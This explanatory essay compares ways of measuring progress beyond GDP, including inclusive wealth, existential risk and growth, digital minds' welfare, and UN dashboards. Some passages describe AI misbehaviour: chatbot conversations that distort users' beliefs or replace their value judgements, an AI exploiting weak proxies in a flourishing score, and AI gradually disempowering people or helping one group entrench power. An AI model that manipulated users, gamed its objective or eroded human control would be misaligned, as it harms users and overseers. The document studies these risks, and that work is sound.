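Unlike tonnes of steel, cases of smallpox were a very close measure of what the campaign wanted to change. Most cases were easy to recognise, and an outbreak that officials concealed would soon spread and become harder to hide. Some countries also paid people for reporting cases, whereas Soviet directors earned bonuses only for good news. WHO required a review by outside experts and two years of searching without finding a case before it declared a region free of smallpox, rather than taking governments' word for it.

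A later vaccination programme had weaker checks. From 2000 Gavi, an international vaccine funder, offered poor countries $20 for each additional child who received three doses of a basic childhood vaccine. It audited the countries' records but didn't base the payments on independent surveys. In 2008 Stephen Lim and colleagues compared governments' claims with household surveys in 51 countries. Governments had reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, while the surveys implied 7.4 million, so Gavi had paid almost twice as much as the surveys justified.

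## Long-run measures: wealth, survival and whose welfare counts

GDP, energy capture and life satisfaction all describe the present. The campaign to eradicate smallpox entered GDP mainly as a few years of wages for health workers, although people have benefited from it every year since 1980. A country that pumps its oil twice as fast will have a higher GDP, and its people may well be more satisfied, until the oil runs out. Anyone planning for decades or centuries also needs to know what later generations will inherit and how likely humanity is to survive.

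### Inclusive wealth

Inclusive wealth is the social value of everything a country can use to support people's lives in future, including machines, skills, forests and knowledge. Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues (2012), in *Sustainability and the measurement of wealth*, call it comprehensive wealth and define it as

W = p₁K₁ + p₂K₂ + … + pₙKₙ

where each K is the amount of an asset and each p is its shadow price, meaning the extra wellbeing that one more unit would bring to present and future people. A timber company pays only for the wood in a forest. The forest also prevents erosion and filters water, so its shadow price is higher than its market price.

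Their rule is that wealth per person, at constant shadow prices, should not fall. If each price measures what an asset contributes to wellbeing across generations, a small fall in W means a small fall in that wellbeing, whatever happens to GDP this year.

Imagine an island with a constant population. Loggers fell more trees than the year before, and GDP rises from $100 million to $110 million.

| Asset | Start of year ($ millions) | End of year ($ millions) |
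|---|---|---|
| Machines and buildings | 300 | 320 |
| Skills | 500 | 500 |
| Forest | 200 | 140 |
| Inclusive wealth | 1,000 | 960 |

GDP grew 10 percent, but wealth fell 4 percent because the islanders used up $60 million of forest and added only $20 million of machines. To follow the rule, they would have to invest another $40 million or cut down fewer trees.

Arrow and colleagues applied the rule to data from five countries for 1995 to 2000. The figures are annual growth rates in percent, and the middle column adds gains from better technology.

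| Country | Wealth per person | Wealth per person, with technology | GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.92 | 5.63 | 7.60 |
| India | 0.86 | 2.70 | 3.99 |
| United States | 0.22 | 1.70 | 2.93 |
| Brazil | −0.01 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Venezuela | −0.79 | −2.94 | −1.20 |

Only Venezuela fails the test once technology is included. Brazil barely passes, since its new machines and buildings were worth less than half of the natural capital it lost, and rising education made up the difference. But these figures leave out health. When Arrow and colleagues include it, health is worth more than twice as much as all other assets combined, and Venezuela passes too. Venezuela was running down its oil, so its result depends on the value they assign to longer lives.

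Dasgupta later reviewed the economics of nature for the British Treasury. His 2021 report found that the world's stock of machines and buildings per person doubled between 1992 and 2014, while natural capital per person fell by almost 40 percent.

Rapid automation would make shadow prices very hard to set, because each one depends on a forecast of the whole future. Arrow and colleagues value skills by the wages people can expect to earn with them. On that basis, skills made up about three-quarters of American wealth in 1995, excluding health. A statistician who expected AI to replace most workers would give a law degree a much lower value than one who didn't. The rule also applies only to small changes at constant prices, and automating most work would change nearly every price.

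### Cowen's Wealth Plus

The economist Tyler Cowen wants societies to maximise the sustainable growth rate of Wealth Plus, a broader measure than GDP. This excludes booms that lead to collapse. Schwarz (2019), in a review of Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments*, quotes his definition of Wealth Plus as "the total amount of value produced over a certain time period". It includes what GDP covers, along with leisure, work at home and a pleasant environment.

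Econlib's *How important is economic growth and can we do much about it* traces the proposal to three beliefs: greater wealth, broadly defined, makes people happier; future wellbeing matters as much as present wellbeing; and policy should mostly aim at good consequences while respecting some basic human rights. Because growth compounds, an economy growing 1 percent a year becomes 2.7 times as large over a century, while one growing 2 percent becomes 7.2 times as large. For someone who doesn't discount the future, that extra percentage point of growth is worth more than almost any one-off gain today.

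In Cato Unbound's *The Radicalism of Stubborn Attachments* (2019), Joshua Kim agrees that growth matters but doubts that social spending slows it, and asks Cowen to justify that claim. If Kim is right, Wealth Plus gives no reason to cut public education or oppose a higher minimum wage.

The Cato Institute's *Stubborn Attachments* objects that people will never agree on what Wealth Plus contains. It cites a theorem by Kenneth Arrow, who also helped develop the wealth measure. Suppose three voters rank leisure, income and forests as follows.

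| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leisure | Income | Forests |
| B | Income | Forests | Leisure |
| C | Forests | Leisure | Income |

Two of the three voters prefer leisure to income, two prefer income to forests, and two prefer forests to leisure, so majority voting gives no consistent order. This problem affects every index that combines several goods, including inclusive wealth. It arises when voters can only rank the options. A planner who knows how much each voter would give up for an extra hour of leisure has more information, but she still has to decide how much weight to give each voter's sacrifices.

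Physical limits are a bigger problem for growth as a very long-run goal. At 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, output would multiply by about 10^86, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth in anything physical must stop long before that, and growing faster mostly means reaching the limit earlier. How much this matters depends on how long civilisation lasts. Cowen has said he expects it to last centuries more, not millions of years, and over a few centuries the growth rate makes an enormous difference.

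### A small yearly risk

If the chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation is r each year, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − r)^T.

| Yearly risk | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |

If the annual risk r of civilisation ending stays at 0.1 percent, civilisation would last another 1,000 years on average (1/r). Permanently halving the risk would raise that to 2,000 years and double the expected number of good years. A permanent tenfold rise in income would raise the average American's life satisfaction, and so the value of each year, by only about 10 percent, according to the World Happiness Report's cross-country formula.

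The comparison changes if safety is temporary. Removing the risk completely for one century and then letting it return adds 100 expected years to the original 1,000, the same 10 percent gain as the tenfold rise in income. For someone who cares only about the next 50 years, halving the risk adds about 1 percent. Survival outweighs growth by a wide margin only if people value the distant future and can make the world safer for a very long time.

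Statisticians cannot measure r the way they measure GDP, because an extinct civilisation leaves no one to record the result. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six, or about 0.18 percent a year, but this is his judgement, and other experts give figures far above and below it. Survival probability can still help a government compare policies, because halving one known danger is an improvement whether that danger started at 0.1 percent or 0.01 percent.

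### Whether growth makes survival more likely

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that slowing technology down is often not safer, even when new technology creates danger. Suppose the world faces a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe each year for the next 100 years, until better technology removes the risk. The chance of survival is about 90 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the chance of survival rises to about 95 percent. If technology stops halfway, the yearly risk never ends, and the chance of an eventual catastrophe approaches 100 percent.

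This assumes that advanced technology will be safe. Their second model offers a reason why it might be, even if every invention adds danger. The yearly risk is

δ = c × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of potential consumption that people actually enjoy, and c is a constant. People give up the rest of their potential consumption for safety, for example by paying for disease monitoring or banning a profitable but dangerous process. In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the risk doubles. If they keep consumption at its old level instead, x halves and the risk falls by half (2 × ¼).

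As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend a growing share on safety. Risk then rises at first and later falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern some economists see in pollution. In their model, long-run survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as people get richer. With standard assumptions and a present risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. Jumping ahead ten years in technology would add 0.7 percentage points to that chance. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and aren't a forecast, because the 0.1 percent is an assumption.

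The argument is weaker if the danger comes from inventing itself. If each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, inventing faster doesn't change the total risk, and stopping early would be safest. The model also assumes sensible policy. In a discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that countries take dangerous risks out of fear of their rivals, and would do so however rich they were. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises a similar problem for an economy run by AI. If the AI's values became fixed before anyone realised that more consumption raises the risk, the AI might do too little to reduce that risk.

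In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. Growth above that rate trades safety for consumption, so the result supports acceleration only up to a point. The result also concerns technology as a whole, and a government can still reduce risk by speeding up work on vaccines and slowing down work on tools for engineering viruses.

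### Spending the universe's resources

Trammell's idea is to use energy consumption to track how fast a civilisation spends its inheritance. This works for stored resources, since burning oil or uranium leaves less for later, but not for starlight. The Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, and nearly all of it disappears into space. Capturing more of it would raise a civilisation's place on the Kardashev scale but take nothing from future people. An index of spending would therefore have to count fuel and exclude sunlight that would otherwise go to waste.

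Some resources are also lost while nobody uses them. Ord calculates that each year the expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of the galaxies we could ever affect out of reach. The expected loss from a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction is about five million times as large. So even someone who hopes to settle distant galaxies has little reason to hurry if haste adds noticeably to that risk.

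### How good the future is if people survive

In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill argued, in a series of essays for Forethought, that people who care about the long term have concentrated too much on survival. The expected value of the future is the chance that we survive multiplied by how good the future will be if we do. If the chance of survival is 80 percent, but the surviving world achieves only 10 percent of its potential value, the expected value is 8 percent of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise that to 10 percent, while making the surviving world as good as possible would raise it to 80 percent, a gain 36 times as large.

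MacAskill thinks a low figure like 10 percent is plausible because one serious moral mistake could waste most of the future's value. A rich and peaceful society might, for example, mistreat billions of digital minds without noticing. But the conclusion depends heavily on that figure, and nobody knows what the best possible future would be like. If a free and prosperous world would instead achieve 90 percent of what is possible, the conclusion reverses, because making survival certain would add 18 points and perfecting the result only 8.

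Survivors can also correct their mistakes, which is a good reason to put survival first. MacAskill answers that AI could make some mistakes permanent, for example by helping one group hold power indefinitely.

### Output per human and output per mind

World output is about $120 trillion a year, or $15,000 for each of 8 billion people. Suppose 800 billion digital workers join them and output rises 20-fold.

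| | Today | With digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| World output | $120 trillion | $2,400 trillion |
| Output per human | $15,000 | $300,000 |
| Output per mind | $15,000 | $2,970 |

Output per human rises 20-fold while output per mind falls by four-fifths. If the digital workers are tools, output per mind makes no more sense than output per tractor. If they have interests of their own, output per human has the same flaw as income per free person in the American South before the Civil War, which looked high partly because it left out enslaved workers.

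Counting minds is also harder than counting people. A company can run a thousand copies of one model for an hour and then delete them, and it isn't clear whether they count as one mind, a thousand or none. And output per mind doesn't measure how well a digital worker lives, since the worker might need nothing but electricity.

Total and average welfare disagree even more sharply. Suppose we add a trillion digital minds to a future with 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 8 on a scale where zero is a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding.

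| Digital minds | Total welfare (billions) | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 8 |
| A trillion, each at 1 | 1,080 | 1.07 |
| A trillion, each at −0.1 | −20 | −0.02 |
| A trillion, with no welfare at all | 80 | 8 |

Anyone who maximises the total should create the trillion minds at 1, although their lives are barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called a similar result the "repugnant conclusion". Maximising the average avoids it but has its own absurd result. If everyone suffers at −10, adding people who suffer at −9 raises the average, so it counts as an improvement.

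In the last row, the machines feel nothing. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom went further and imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels with nobody left to benefit from them, which he called "a Disneyland without children". Such a society could have higher energy capture, real GDP and AI capability than ever before.

Whether AI systems have any welfare is an open question. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues assessed AI systems against leading scientific theories of consciousness. They concluded that no existing system was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. The neuroscientist Anil Seth is more doubtful, because he thinks consciousness may depend on being alive. Asking the systems doesn't settle the question, since they learn from human writing and can describe joy or pain whether or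 not they feel anything.

This doubt makes it hard to base policy on total welfare. If there is a 10 percent chance that each of the trillion minds has a welfare of 1, they add 100 billion to the expected total, more than all the humans combined. A government that used this total would let a probability that nobody knows how to estimate outweigh the welfare of everyone it governs. But ignoring the probability might cause enormous suffering. Until the evidence improves, it makes more sense to report human welfare separately and treat possible harm to digital minds as a risk to limit.

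### Growth without human influence

People could also survive and live well but lose their say in what happens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this gradual disempowerment, and it could happen without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want. Each loss of influence makes others more likely, because companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to push for laws that weaken people's position further.

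GDP could keep rising while households' share of the economy shrinks. Household spending makes up roughly two-thirds of the American economy. If the economy grew tenfold while household spending only doubled, that share would fall to about 14 percent, and most output would go to someone or something other than households. Labour's share of income would be an incomplete warning that people were losing influence, because they can also have influence as owners and voters.

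Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, note that researchers have no widely accepted measure of this erosion. They propose looking at decisive coalitions, the groups that can settle a question if their members agree. On a five-person committee that decides by majority, any three members are enough, so there are ten possible winning trios.

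| Committee | Trios of humans only | Mixed trios | Trios of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 humans, 2 AI systems | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 humans, 3 AI systems | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The smallest winning group has three members in every row, so only its composition shows that replacing a third human leaves people unable to decide anything without AI. Moon and Boudreaux suggest setting a minimum human presence in areas such as military decisions, and testing whether organisations could take decisions back from AI. Votes don't capture all of an AI's influence. If five humans choose from a shortlist that an AI system wrote, the first row still applies, even though the AI may have made most of the decision. Moon and Boudreaux treat this control of the agenda as a separate way for people to lose influence.

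Other measures are meant to capture how much a person can steer events. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a good one must separate control from luck. POWER, an established measure, averages how well someone could do across many possible goals. It gives a high score to a person who receives rewards whatever she does, even though she controls nothing. Most people in a rich automated economy could be in that position. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong human influence). It adds that a low score describes only the present, and that disempowerment is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain influence.

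Some evidence about individuals comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to find those that could distort users' beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Among conversations that users rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who gave ratings might explain that. Users also rated these conversations more favourably than average, so a satisfaction survey could miss the problem or even count it as progress. But a study of single chats can't show whether people are losing control of companies or governments.

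*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that AI systems that truly shared human goals could give people more effective control over their circumstances. Refusing to hand over decisions might then be a grave mistake. This argument is strong if people can check that the systems share their goals and can replace them if they don't. Measures of reversibility would have to test both conditions.

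Another reply is that people could live comfortably for a long time without working, as retired people do now, on shares, pensions and public benefits. But retired people also vote, and the courts that protect their savings belong to states that still depend on human taxpayers and officials. Owners who contributed nothing beyond their capital would have to rely on their claims still being honoured in an economy run by AI.

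## Dashboards, single indices and how governments choose between them

No single measure covers income, survival and human influence, so a government needs several. It can merge them into one index or report them side by side as a dashboard, and the choice matters most when an option scores well on one measure and badly on another. In this invented example, a country could have either of two automated economies in 2050. The scores run from 0 to 100.

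| | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | 90 | 60 |
| Real GDP | 90 | 65 |
| Human capability | 60 | 75 |
| Life satisfaction | 40 | 70 |
| **Simple average** | 70 | 67.5 |
| **Average with life satisfaction counted twice** | 64 | 68 |
| **Geometric mean** | 66.4 | 67.3 |
| **Simple average without energy** | 63.3 | 70 |

A wins on the simple average, but each of the other three methods puts B ahead. B overtakes A once life satisfaction gets more than about 31 percent of the weight, if the other measures share the rest equally. Leaving out energy is also easy to defend, since high energy use is partly a drawback. Better data would not settle which future is better, because everyone in this example already agrees on the data.

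### One number or many

In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on measuring progress. The commission wanted to keep measures of present wellbeing separate from measures of sustainability. Its 2009 report compared the two to a car's speed and remaining fuel. A driver needs to know both, and a dial that added them together would be useless.

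But the commission also saw the appeal of an index. Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, quotes its complaint that large dashboards mix different indicators without ranking them by importance, and lack the attraction of a single headline figure. The commission also criticised composite indices, because their designers publish the weights but seldom justify the value judgements behind them. It recommended that statistical offices publish enough data for people to build several different indices.

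A single headline number makes it harder for a government to select only favorable evidence. Suppose a dashboard has 31 indicators, each equally likely to rise or fall in a given year, independently of the others. There is a 98.5 percent chance that at least ten will improve, so a minister will nearly always have ten successes to announce. With a single index, voters can see whether the score rose, but a dashboard also shows them what they lost. If Future A's score rises because output growth outweighs a fall in life satisfaction, voters can't see that fall in the average.

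Fleurbaey thinks governments need both a dashboard and a single index. A minister who chooses consistently between options is already giving each measure a weight, even if she never writes it down. And if an index falls, she has to look at its components to find out what to fix. The argument is persuasive for one consistent person, but cabinets and coalitions often aren't consistent.

Fleurbaey would publish several indices, each with its own dashboard, because people disagree about justice. A utilitarian could use average life satisfaction. A libertarian could look at the share of market income people keep after taxes and benefits. Someone who cares about opportunity could compare people from different family backgrounds.

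An egalitarian could start by adjusting each person's income for other aspects of their life, such as how long they can expect to live. Suppose a woman has an income of $40,000 and a life expectancy of 70, and 80 counts as a good lifespan. If people would give up about 3 percent of their income for each extra year of life, her situation is about as good as having $30,000 and living to 80. The egalitarian would then average the adjusted incomes, giving more weight to people with less. For two people at $20,000 and $60,000, one standard formula gives $30,000 instead of the ordinary average of $40,000. Politicians could still quote whichever index suited them, but the value judgement behind each one would be public.

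### The United Nations' 31 indicators

In the 2024 Pact for the Future, UN member states asked for a limited number of indicators that would complement GDP and suit every country. In May 2025, the Secretary-General appointed 14 experts, led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig, to the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP. The group's *Counting What Counts* (2026) proposed a four-part dashboard.

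| Part | Number of indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Peace, human rights and respect for the planet | 5 | Deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current wellbeing | 14 | Household disposable income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1 percent, poverty rate |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Stock of machines and buildings, trust in other people, environmental assets |

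Nearly half of the indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members adopted in 2015. Many countries therefore already collect the data.

The experts call it "myopic" to judge AI only by what it adds to GDP, since AI could bring mass unemployment and new weapons along with faster productivity growth. They expect AI to affect every part of their framework, but none of the 31 indicators measures it directly. The closest is people's computing skills, which the group admits doesn't fully capture who gains and who loses from digital technology. The dashboard would show some of AI's effects, such as more people out of work or a larger share of wealth going to the richest 1 percent, but no indicator tracks the risk of a catastrophe.

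Several of the figures are also published two to four years late. An economy growing 15 percent a year would be 32 to 75 percent larger by then.

The group could not agree on a headline number and gave two examples instead. The first adjusts household income per person for inequality, raising it for countries that are more equal than the world median in a chosen base year and lowering it for those that are less equal. The second makes further deductions where health, the environment or other conditions fall short. Calculating these deductions requires knowing how much income people would give up for each improvement. Researchers have good estimates for life expectancy, but not for many of the other conditions.

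Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed 13 publications that responded to the report. Most writers welcomed the framework, but several thought 31 indicators were too many to guide decisions or compete with GDP, and doubted that poorer countries could collect data for all of them. Others wanted better coverage of biodiversity. The most common recommendation was to develop one or more headline indicators, although some writers warned that a single figure would defeat the framework's purpose.

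Governments are divided over the same question. According to the United Nations (2026), some want no headline number, some want a few and others want a single composite index. They began informal talks in May 2026, and in September member states received a paper, informed by more than 160 submissions, on the main elements of a possible agreement. The talks resumed in November, led by Spain and Malaysia, who plan further consultations before negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Some countries are acting before an agreement is reached. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own data, and Britain already tracks 59 wellbeing indicators.

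### A headline number for output and living standards

Two months before the expert group reported, Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing Beyond GDP*, had suggested a headline number called Gross National Sustainable Development (GNSD). They work with UN bodies but wrote in their own names. In the simplest version,

GNSD = 0.5 × GDP per person + 0.5 × living standards index

The index covers five areas: work, disposable income, the cost of necessities, economic security and environmental security. Samans and colleagues leave out life satisfaction and trust because they think economists will more readily accept material measures. They expect AI to widen the gap between average output and the living standards of ordinary households, which would make GDP alone a worse guide.

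Dollars and index scores need a common scale before they can be added. Suppose each measure starts at 100, then GDP per person rises 32 percent, as total GDP does in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, while living standards fall 5 percent. With equal weights, GNSD rises 13.5 percent. With 60 percent of the weight on living standards, it still rises 9.8 percent. A government could therefore report a large improvement even though most people's lives had got worse.

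Samans and colleagues recognise that averages can hide failures, so they would publish a fuller dashboard of 40 to 50 indicators every few years. Another problem is that their income component includes labour productivity, which AI could raise without raising anyone's pay.

The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP, 2026) proposes a simpler approach, which is to report GDP beside a measure of disposable income from the 2025 national accounts rules that also counts services such as free schooling and health care. Two numbers are nearly as easy to follow as one, and readers can see a fall in either even when the other rises. But the income figure is still a total, so it would need a median or a measure of inequality beside it.

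### What changed in New Zealand and Wales

New Zealand's Labour-led government introduced a "Wellbeing Budget" in 2019. Ministries seeking new money had to show how their plans would serve five priorities, including mental health and child wellbeing. The largest visible change was a NZ$1.9 billion mental health package, part of which put support workers in family doctors' clinics. But a national inquiry had called for a major expansion of such services the year before, so the government might have paid for it anyway. The new process also applied mainly to new spending, which was only a few percent of the budget.

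A 2020 New Zealand law required governments to state wellbeing objectives with each budget and the Treasury to report on wellbeing at least every four years. The National-led coalition that took office in 2023 dropped the "Wellbeing Budget" name. It still had to state wellbeing objectives, but chose economic growth, better public services and lower deficits. In 2025 it also introduced a bill to remove wellbeing from the legal purpose of local councils. A National-led government had removed it in 2012, and Labour had restored it in 2019.

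The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP cites New Zealand as evidence that wellbeing measures last when governments build them into ordinary budgeting. The reporting duty outlasted the government that created it, but the priorities changed with the next election.

Wales put more of its framework into law. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 sets seven goals for public bodies and created an independent commissioner to advise them. The Act's influence is easiest to see in road building. In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, although a planning inspector had supported it. The commissioner had opposed the road, but Drakeford cited its cost and environmental damage, so the Act was at most one reason. In 2023, after a wider review, the Welsh government dropped or reworked most of its other major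 road schemes.

The commissioner can't overrule public bodies, and the courts have given the Act little force. In 2019 a judge refused to let campaigners use it to challenge a school closure, calling its duty deliberately vague and aspirational. Wales's Auditor General concluded in 2025 that the Act was not driving the system-wide change it was meant to bring. Labour led every Welsh government during the Act's first decade, so those years don't show whether it would survive a government that opposed it.

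### Flourishing Metrics

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose a framework designed for AI. Their Flourishing Metrics cover physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. Surveys are too slow and expensive for companies that adopt AI quickly, they argue, so they add data such as sickness absence, volunteering and air quality. They then define

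return on flourishing = change in flourishing / resources invested

Suppose a company spends $1 million on AI tools and its workers' average score rises from 60 to 63. The return is 3 points per million dollars. If the score would have risen to 62 anyway, the tools added only 1 point. Ruan and colleagues say they want to measure this causal effect, but their detailed formula subtracts the earlier score from the later one. To measure the causal effect, the company would need a comparison group. It would also need to consider the size of the gain, because a cheap project can have a high return and help hardly anyone.

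Their basic score is a weighted sum, so higher pay could cancel out greater loneliness. They would add safeguards against serious losses in any one area or group, which is sensible but means that a project can't be judged by its return alone. The faster data can also mislead. For example, sickness absence may rise because people are more ill or because they feel freer to stay at home.

Ruan and colleagues also suggest including flourishing in the objectives of AI systems and giving it more weight as goods become abundant. An AI system that maximised this score would have a strong incentive to exploit the score's weak proxies. Ruan and colleagues accept that nobody has calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a field trial, and say it isn't ready to be used as a reward for AI systems. For now, it is more useful as a checklist for workplace trials.

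### The case against pursuing growth

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose changing the goal as well as the measure. They argue that AI developed in an economy that pursues endless growth is likely to serve growth at the expense of people and the environment. They think rich countries should stop pursuing GDP because economic activity uses energy and materials, extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have met their needs, and growth is slowing anyway.

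They would replace maximising with "satisficing", which means meeting several minimum standards without pushing any one goal to the extreme. They follow the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", whose inner ring marks the least that people need, such as food, health and education, and whose outer ring marks environmental limits. In the example of the two futures, a floor of 50 for every measure would rule out A, because its life satisfaction is only 40. A ceiling of 80 on energy would also rule out A. If both futures passed, however, the method would provide no way to rank them.

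Their proposed policies include caps on data centres' energy use, "compute budgets", a job guarantee and a preference for AI tools over AI agents that act on their own.

Some technologists hold nearly the opposite view. The investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* says that everything good comes from growth, and calls for intelligence and energy use to drive each other up without limit. That makes energy capture a target, which rewards waste.

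There are better arguments for growth. Sharing today's world output equally would leave everyone with only about a sixth of American output per person. O'Neill and colleagues direct their criticism at rich countries, but those countries develop many of the medicines and machines that poorer ones later use. Their claim about income is also too strong, since Stevenson and Wolfers found no clear point at which life satisfaction stops rising with income. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models, halting technological progress could prolong a dangerous period.

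O'Neill and colleagues make a stronger case about the environment. More efficient technology can lead people to use more of it, which a binding cap prevents but an efficiency standard doesn't. But a government can cap energy use or emissions without giving up on growth, and many economists who favour growth support pollution taxes, as O'Neill and colleagues do. The remaining disagreement is about whether a rich country should welcome growth that stays within such limits. Nobody has tested O'Neill and colleagues' claim that AI would be safer in a post-growth economy, and AI companies would still compete for power and prestige if governments stopped watching GDP.

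### Matching measures to decisions

A finance ministry can still set its budget by quarterly GDP figures, provided it also tracks who receives the income.

Safety rules need a separate test for each danger, and failing any one should trigger a closer look. But if five independent tests each wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless models, 23 percent of harmless models will fail at least one. Regulators should therefore confirm a failure before taking a major step such as blocking a release.

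Power stations and grids last for decades, so planners need to know future electricity demand and cost, rather than current use. For strategy over generations, inclusive wealth is a better guide than GDP, but Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari note that few studies have applied such measures in developing countries. A government could pair measures with decisions as follows.

| Decision | Measures to use | What to check them against |
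|---|---|---|
| Tax and spending | Real GDP, tax receipts and labour's share of income; cost per WELLBY when comparing programmes | Median household income |
| Safety triggers | Tests for each specific danger; training compute to decide which models to examine first | Repeat tests that developers haven't seen, and reports of real incidents |
| Infrastructure | Forecast demand, spare capacity and the price of electricity | Emissions, household bills and efficiency gains that could cut demand |
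| Long-run strategy | Inclusive wealth, estimates of catastrophic risk, and people's ability to take decisions back from AI | Life satisfaction each year, and VSL-based estimates of welfare each decade |
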